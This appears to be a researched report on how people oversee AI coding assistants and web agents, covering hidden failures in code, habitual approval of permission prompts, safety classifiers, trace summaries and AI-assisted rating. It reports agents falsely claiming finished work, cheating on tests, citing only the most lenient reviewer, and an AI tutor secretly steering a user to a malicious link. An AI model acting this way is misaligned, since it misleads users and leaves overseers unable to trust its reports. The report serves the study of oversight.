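```python
def delivery_charge(country, weight_kg):
    try:
        return RATES[country] * weight_kg
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The function looks up the country's rate and multiplies it by the parcel's weight. "UK" isn't in the price list, so the lookup fails. The "except" line catches the failure, and the function returns zero.

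| What the programmer sees | Without the error handling | With the error handling |
|---|---|---|
| German order | The correct charge | The correct charge |
| British order | The program stops and names the missing code, "UK" | "Delivery: £0.00" |
| Tests that use only German and French orders | All pass | All pass |

The programmer sees a tidy function, a row of green ticks and a checkout page that seems to offer free delivery. If 500 British customers a month should have paid £6 each, the shop loses £3,000 a month without an error message. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but the extra lines in this function hide the failure while looking like careful programming.

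A test with a British order would expose the mistake, but somebody has to think to write one. If the assistant also writes the tests, it may add one that expects a charge of zero for an unknown country, and that test will pass too.

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) shows that code can pass its tests and still be insecure. In the study, 18 programmers, nearly all of them students, did four short tasks each. Their code passed all the supplied tests in 70 of 72 attempts, yet much of it had security holes. With an ordinary assistant, everyone who did the password task stored the passwords insecurely. A test of registration doesn't catch this flaw, because the program still registers new users correctly. The researchers chose tasks that were likely to provoke insecure code, so these results don't show how common the problem is.

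### Changes too large to read

Programmers usually review a change as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. An assistant can produce a diff that covers dozens of files in one session. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands themselves. They found that 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. The sample wasn't representative, and these answers don't show how many errors the developers missed.

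Reviewers still put effort into checking AI-generated code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in open-source projects, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Reviewers may be more careful with AI code, or the code may have more problems or be harder to understand.

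*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, Meta's system for directing the attention of code reviewers. ARCTIC uses the programmer's conversation with the assistant to infer what the programmer wanted. It then scores what Meta calls "drift", how far the code departs from that aim, and picks out the passages that most need human review.

The passages the system flags are its weakest part. On 208 diffs with a known problem, its top five findings included that problem only 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Meta's previous AI reviewer. Someone who read only those five passages would therefore miss the known problem in about nine diffs out of ten. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 9.8%, because the benchmark counts only problems that human reviewers had commented on, and some of the other passages may contain defects that those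 reviewers missed.

The drift score looks more useful. Between two versions of a diff, programmers who saw the score reduced drift by 5.76 points more, on a 100-point scale, than those who didn't. But the programmers who saw it had chosen to use the interface that showed it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

Meta also let some programmers release changes without a colleague's review if ARCTIC's signals were good. It has attributed no defects to these changes, but programmers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. Both rates are low, and the comparison wasn't randomised, so it doesn't prove that skipping the review did harm. But the higher reversal rate is a reason not to take the lack of attributed defects as proof of safety, because a silent error can remain in a product for months before anyone traces it to a particular change.

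A diff also leaves out how the assistant arrived at the code. It wouldn't show, for example, that the assistant had added the error handling in the delivery function only after the program crashed. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) found that the record of an agent's attempts can help AI reviewers find problems, depending on how they receive it.

### One click to accept

Accepting code takes much less effort than reading it. In *VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with AI, users can accept or reject changes to a file or to the whole codebase with one button. They can preview the site first, but a preview would show a broken menu and not an insecurely stored password.

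Anaya González and colleagues found that programmers took 36 seconds on average to accept a suggestion from an ordinary code-completion assistant. With HiLDe, an assistant that marks important choices in the code and offers alternatives, they took 76 seconds.

The ordinary assistant also offered up to five complete alternatives, often nearly identical. Five of the 18 programmers took the repetition as a sign that the code was right. One concluded that a pattern was "standard procedure" because it kept appearing. Repeated suggestions from one model are not independent evidence, so showing five similar versions can make a common mistake look like a convention.

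### Which code should an assistant highlight?

Highlighting doubtful code could make programmers pause in the right places. The idea needs a definition of "doubtful", and Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two. (Vasconcelos also led the maze experiments on the effort of checking.)

A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. One version of the highlights marked tokens with a probability below 0.694. The other marked tokens that a programmer was likely to change. The researchers chose these by having six programmers correct each piece of code beforehand and marking the tokens that at least four had edited.

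Thirty programmers then had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks, starting from flawed AI-written code. Each programmer used both kinds of highlight and also worked without any.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
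| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave programmers no benefit over showing code without highlights. Programmers were faster when the tokens likely to be edited were highlighted than when improbable tokens were, and they typed less than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

An improbable token is often correct. For example, a model naming a variable has many good options, so each one gets a low probability. A model can also assign a high probability to a common mistake. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, the code added an unwanted "0" to every answer. Highlights of improbable tokens marked correct words such as "if" and "return", while the other version marked only the "0".

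That version had something close to an answer key because six people had already corrected the same code. It also didn't stop programmers from trusting the tests too much. Deleting the "0" was enough to pass every test for the base 7 task, but the program still failed in one rare case. Eight of the 30 programmers didn't fix that error, and the proportions were similar with and without highlights.

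Microsoft cites this experiment in its framework, which suggests highlighting low-probability words. For code, at least, the experiment is evidence against that suggestion.

Later researchers tried to predict the necessary edits without an answer key. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, scored several methods by how much they improved on a constant guess:

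skill score = 1 − (squared error of the method ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A method for estimating each line's chance of needing an edit scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it does no better than giving every line the same chance, and below 0 if it does worse. On lines of code written by GPT-4o, raw token probabilities scored −0.34. A small trained classifier that reads a language model's internal representation of the code scored 0.17. But it scored at most 0.08 on realistic code from GitHub projects when its training had included no code of that kind, so a product would need training data that resembles its customers' code.

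HiLDe highlights a token only if a different choice would significantly change what the program does, and a second model explains the alternatives, such as stronger ways of protecting a password. Programmers' code contained 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe than with the ordinary assistant (an average of 2.67, against 3.89). Tasks took about two minutes longer with HiLDe, a difference just short of statistical significance.

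In the file-access task, programmers using HiLDe often picked a safer option that it suggested, but none used the function that would have closed the security hole completely. One programmer using the ordinary assistant did solve the problem, after reading outside documentation. A list of alternatives can therefore improve code and still lead programmers to stop searching too early, as a ranked list of diagnoses seems to do with radiologists.

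An assistant could also use its uncertainty to correct code before anyone sees it. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tested this and reported a strong negative result. Even a good measure of uncertainty would miss wrong code that the model rates as almost certainly right.

### Approving by habit

A coding agent asks the programmer's permission before it does something that could cause damage, such as running a command. These actions need a separate check because the diff may not show their effects. A command can delete a database or send a password elsewhere without changing the code.

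Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show overreliance. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

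Anthropic also ran the commands through the classifier in its "auto mode", which blocks risky actions without asking the user. This breakdown comes from the published totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Asking a person to approve every command as a second check would therefore add very little.

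Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers whose files are at risk. The block rate also has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits habit better than lack of knowledge.

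The habit is also easy to understand. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds, a programmer would spend more than four hours reading prompts to find each dangerous command. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

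Developers who review code carefully aren't reliably careful when approving an agent's actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who weren't (43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

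Showing fewer permission prompts would probably help more than wording them more sternly. An agent could run harmless commands without asking, work in a sealed-off copy of the project where mistakes can be undone, and ask only before the few actions that are neither harmless nor reversible. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### "The work is complete"

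An agent usually ends a task with a short summary of its work, which may be the only thing the programmer reads closely. This summary is sometimes false. In the survey, 41% of developers often encountered agents that reported finishing a task when parts were missing or broken.

The research group Epoch AI found that models overstated their results on a much larger task. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and their answer is "not yet". The models had to invent a way of training AI that worked as well as a recent human method they had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

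The test covers one research problem, so it doesn't show how often false reports occur in ordinary programming. But a manager who receives only the write-up can't compare it with measured results, as Epoch AI could.

A report can also mislead by quoting selectively. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a study in which two agents spent up to six days on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents had several AI tools review their drafts and cited the most lenient one in their final reports. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both agents' work.

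Test results are sometimes misleading. The evaluation group METR (2026) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks, in human working hours, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted attempts at cheating as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable, but the gap shows how much a test result can depend on whether someone checks how the model passed.

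OpenAI acknowledges the problem in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that, according to the card, the model sometimes cheats. A cheating rate doesn't measure how honestly the model reports ordinary failures, though. To give customers that information, a developer would have to publish the share of failed tasks in which the model's final message disclosed the failure.

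Programmers can rely more on an agent's success messages when the agent reports more of its failures, even if it completes no more tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 5 of its 20 failures. The programmer receives 95 success messages, of which 15 (16%) are false. If the agent reported 15 failures instead, only 5 of 85 success messages (6%) would be false. A product could also build part of the message from records instead of the model's prose, listing which tests ran, which failed, and whether the agent changed or skipped any of them.

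### The framework applied to a coding assistant

| Risk factor | Coding assistant |
|---|---|
| **AI mistakes** | Code that hides its own failures; security holes; errors in rare cases; missing parts behind a report of success; harmful commands that leave no sign in the code. Compilers and tests expose few of these |
| **Impact** | Low for a prototype that its author will throw away. Severe for software that handles payments, personal data or medical equipment, where one error can affect every user |
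| **User characteristics** | Risk is highest for programmers who don't know the language, the codebase or the relevant security practices. Experienced ones may also approve commands by habit |

Tests save the most checking work when the programmer can state the right answer in advance, as with a delivery charge. Once written, they can check every later version in seconds. They give false assurance when they omit the case that fails or a property such as security, or when the assistant wrote them from the same misunderstanding as the code.

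Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 changes, of which 200 are wrong, and independent tests catch 160 of the errors. Even if reviewers see the green ticks and stop reading the code, only 40 errors get through. Without tests, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the errors by eye to do as well, so the tests are worth having even if they make reviewers complacent. But if the assistant writes its own tests and they catch only 100 errors, the other 100 get through, and reviewers see the same green ticks. For code that handles money or personal data, a team should therefore have a person choose the test cases, preferably before the assistant writes the code.

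## Agents that carry out long tasks, and the people who check them

People can test the code a coding agent writes, but an agent that shops, compares prices or fills in forms on the web may leave only an answer. The person who asked for it has often been doing something else while the agent worked.

Many products show a trace, the record of the agent's plan, actions and reasons, so that a person can check the work. A browser agent's trace usually consists of a list of planned steps, a sentence or two about each click, short summaries of groups of clicks, and screenshots. Few people will read a full trace because it takes so long, but a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

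Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found in *HANSEL* that agents took an average of about 12 steps per task across 96 web tasks, and only three of those steps contained evidence for the answer. The rest included failed attempts, abandoned searches and scrolling.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions, which averaged about 61 actions each. The agent's closing message referred to about one action in eleven. Most of the omitted actions were presumably routine, and a message that listed them all would just be another log. The messages covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, which is more worrying because a reader can't use a thin report as a warning. The further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

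The full trace of a failed run often contains a clue to the error. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs included something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, or nearly two-thirds of all failures, no agent acted on it. The finding concerns agents checking themselves and each other, so it doesn't show whether people would have spotted the same clues.

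### Three studies of a browser agent

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research system that lets people edit an agent's plan, take over its browser and approve actions that can't be undone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

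In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Wrong final results | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | An item was missing |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetisers |
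| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the youth price |

The one failure with the pizza order came from a participant who also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant needed to check the cart to catch the error, because the log itself was wrong and reading it more carefully would not have helped.

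In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. No single step was wrong, so a list of steps gives the reader little reason to question the assumption.

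The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished trace. The full trace stayed available beside each one.

| Display | What it shows | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on correct results | Average time on wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
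| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Participants who approved a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent clicked the right filter. The specification directs attention to the result instead, but it took the longest, and participants returned to the full trace more often with it than with the other two.

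The ranking of the displays is uncertain because each had its own three tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. The percentages for wrong results also appear to come from only 23 judgments per display (9, 12 and 15 correct).

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface, and half the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per result and could use the web freely.

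| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct results, because people rejected two of them with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. People who missed an error felt surer of themselves with the new interface.

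The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. A green light beside a wrong diagnosis has the same weakness. An automated checklist could add its own mistakes.

Seeing what the agent saw is more useful to the user than a tick. An ordinary link to a shopping or housing site often opens the page without the filters the agent applied, so the user has to set them again. Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the searches and filters restored. In one task, an agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the restored page showed the wrong location in its search box.

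Fourteen people tested HANSEL against a display with source links, and both displays showed the full list of steps. When they got the answer right, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the other display. They gave the right answer in 46 of 56 tasks with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with the other display, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with Magentic-UI, the evidence that a better display saves time is stronger than the evidence that it helps people catch more mistakes.

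### What 12 participants can support

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and confidence ratings can go on the same scale:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. When people found the error, they took about 41 seconds less with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and multiplying by J gives −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

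A large g can still be due to chance, which is why the intervals matter. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study neither shows nor rules out an improvement in accuracy. A study with this design would need roughly 240 participants to reliably detect a true effect of 0.18.

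The interval for the confidence result only just excludes zero. The result rests on 22 missed errors and is one of several comparisons the researchers made. Some of those errors must come from the same people, which the usual formula ignores, so the interval is probably too narrow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the study's low statistical power and call for more research on whether the higher confidence leads to worse decisions.

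The studies give good reason to think that people miss many of an agent's errors even under favourable conditions. These participants had used agents before, knew they were there to judge the result, and had the full trace in front of them. A catch rate of 13 in 24 has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 72%. Even at the top of that range, people would miss more than a quarter of the errors. They would probably check less at work, as several participants admitted.

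### AI help for the person checking

When a trace is too long for a person to judge alone, another model could help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 items included factual questions, messages from an AI that might be deceptive, and plans that a household robot should perhaps refuse to carry out. Only 106 were transcripts from a benchmark of agents that may be secretly pursuing a harmful goal, so the study is indirect evidence about long traces.

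With the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three candidate answers and a short reason for each. The software shuffled them and hid the model's confidence, so that people wouldn't just choose the answer with the highest confidence. With the second, which the researchers call iterative subtask delegation, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about and left the others to the rater, who could also edit its answers. The model then split the unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

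The table shows how often the most common answer among three raters was correct. The figures for items the model got right follow from the published ones.

| | All items | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet's items:** no help | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| **Sonnet's items:** candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| **Gemini's items:** no help | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| **Gemini's items:** subtasks | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

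Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters with help corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors. This drop doesn't show in the average, as in the invented example in the first section. Some of the missed errors concerned safety. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

When the model's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, few people chose the right one, even though listing alternatives should have warned them that the top answer might be wrong. Of those who picked a listed answer, 11% chose the right one on the deception items and 16% did on a set of items about which of two replies a user preferred. The answers were in random order, so position can't explain this. The model's reasons probably explain it, because a model that ranks a wrong answer first tends to write a better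 case for it.

In one deception item, an AI assistant had implied that a user was male and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people without help recognised the denial as deceptive. Sonnet's panel suggested "not deceptive", on the grounds that the assistant had truthfully admitted it didn't know, but also mentioned the correct reading as an alternative. Two of the three people who saw the panel chose "not deceptive".

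Subtasks failed differently. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying missing ones. This can mislead raters. On a question about a Danish film director, three raters each started from a different fact the model had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director, although Gemini had answered the question correctly on its own.

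Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They collected data for each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Each kind of help also used a different model, so they can't separate the effect of the help from the effect of the model. On two sets of factual questions, the comparison models could search the web but the assistants couldn't, so the advice people saw may have been worse than the comparison models' answers.

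These limits are serious, but a difference in skill between the groups is unlikely to explain the results. Less skilled raters should do worse on every kind of item. These raters did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as would be expected if they moved towards the model's answers.

### A partial check from an earlier study

An earlier study by some of the same researchers supports half of this result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on 122 items where the model had low confidence.

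| | No help | Two candidate answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| **Model wrong** | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (could be chance) |

The model's help again worked mainly on items the model got right, and people still adopted 61% of its wrong suggestions. But unlike in the October study, accuracy did not fall on the items the model got wrong. One reason may be that people without help were right on only 19% of those items, compared with 37% in October, so the wrong advice had fewer correct answers to replace. The October study also scored individuals instead of groups of three.

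Subtasks showed no such gap between right and wrong items in May, but they failed on every deception item. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving a gardening lesson was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A tool that breaks up an agent's trace could similarly check that each payment went through but not why the agent was paying that account.

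Better designs could improve on the results in both studies because people and models make different mistakes. In October, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. Someone who could always pick the better of the two answers would have scored 78%, against 65% for Sonnet alone. But software can't yet make that choice well. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the human answer and the model's. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone.

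They suggest either asking people for a judgment before showing any advice, or giving them the evidence without the model's verdict. They cite earlier research on fact-checking that gives some support to the second idea. For an agent, that idea would mean showing a person the shopping cart beside the request and asking whether the two match.

### The framework applied to an agent

| Risk factor | Agent that carries out long tasks |
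|---|---|
| **AI mistakes** | A wrong filter, page or location within a sensible plan; an unstated assumption; a false entry in the log; a final report that resembles the plan more than the work. The trace often contains a clue, but people may not find it |
| **Impact** | Low for a price comparison that the user will repeat before buying. Severe if the agent pays, sends or deletes something before anybody looks |
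| **User characteristics** | Risk is highest for people who were away while the agent worked, who run several tasks at once, or who couldn't do the task themselves |

Three of the questions that Passi and colleagues ask need changing when the system acts before anybody reviews its work.

To measure how often mistakes occur, the team should count failed tasks, because a low error rate per step can be misleading. If each step is 99% reliable and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it fails about 11% of 12-step tasks and 46% of 61-step ones. The team should also record where each error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the step people blame often comes later than the one where the wrong belief first entered the agent's plan or notes. A mistake that spoils ten later steps would then count as one failed task with one origin.

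*What happens when users accept a mistake?* Nobody has accepted anything if the agent has already paid. A better question is what the agent will have done by the time somebody finds the mistake, and how much of it they can undo. If people are equally likely to notice errors that they can and can't undo, then

harmful errors = errors × (1 − catch rate × share that people can still undo)

Checking an agent's work before it acts can prevent more harm than a more accurate check afterwards, because some actions can't be undone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 hotel bookings, 20 of them wrong, and customers notice 80% of the mistakes the next day. If they can cancel any booking for a full refund, only the four mistakes they miss do harm. If half of the wrong bookings are non-refundable, 12 mistakes do harm. A check before payment that caught only 60% of the mistakes would reduce that to eight.

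The third question, *How easily can users detect mistakes?*, therefore needs two answers, one for before the action and one for after it. An agent that stopped before every action would produce the habit of approval described in the previous section, but few actions may need a stop. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3% of actions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders. Pausing for each would interrupt the programmer about once every five sessions. The share of irreversible actions would be higher for an agent that sends emails or buys things.

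The team should also extend the questions about users to people who never used the product. If an agent emails a customer the wrong price list, the customer may be the first person able to notice the mistake, but has no trace of the agent's work to read and may not know that an agent sent the email.
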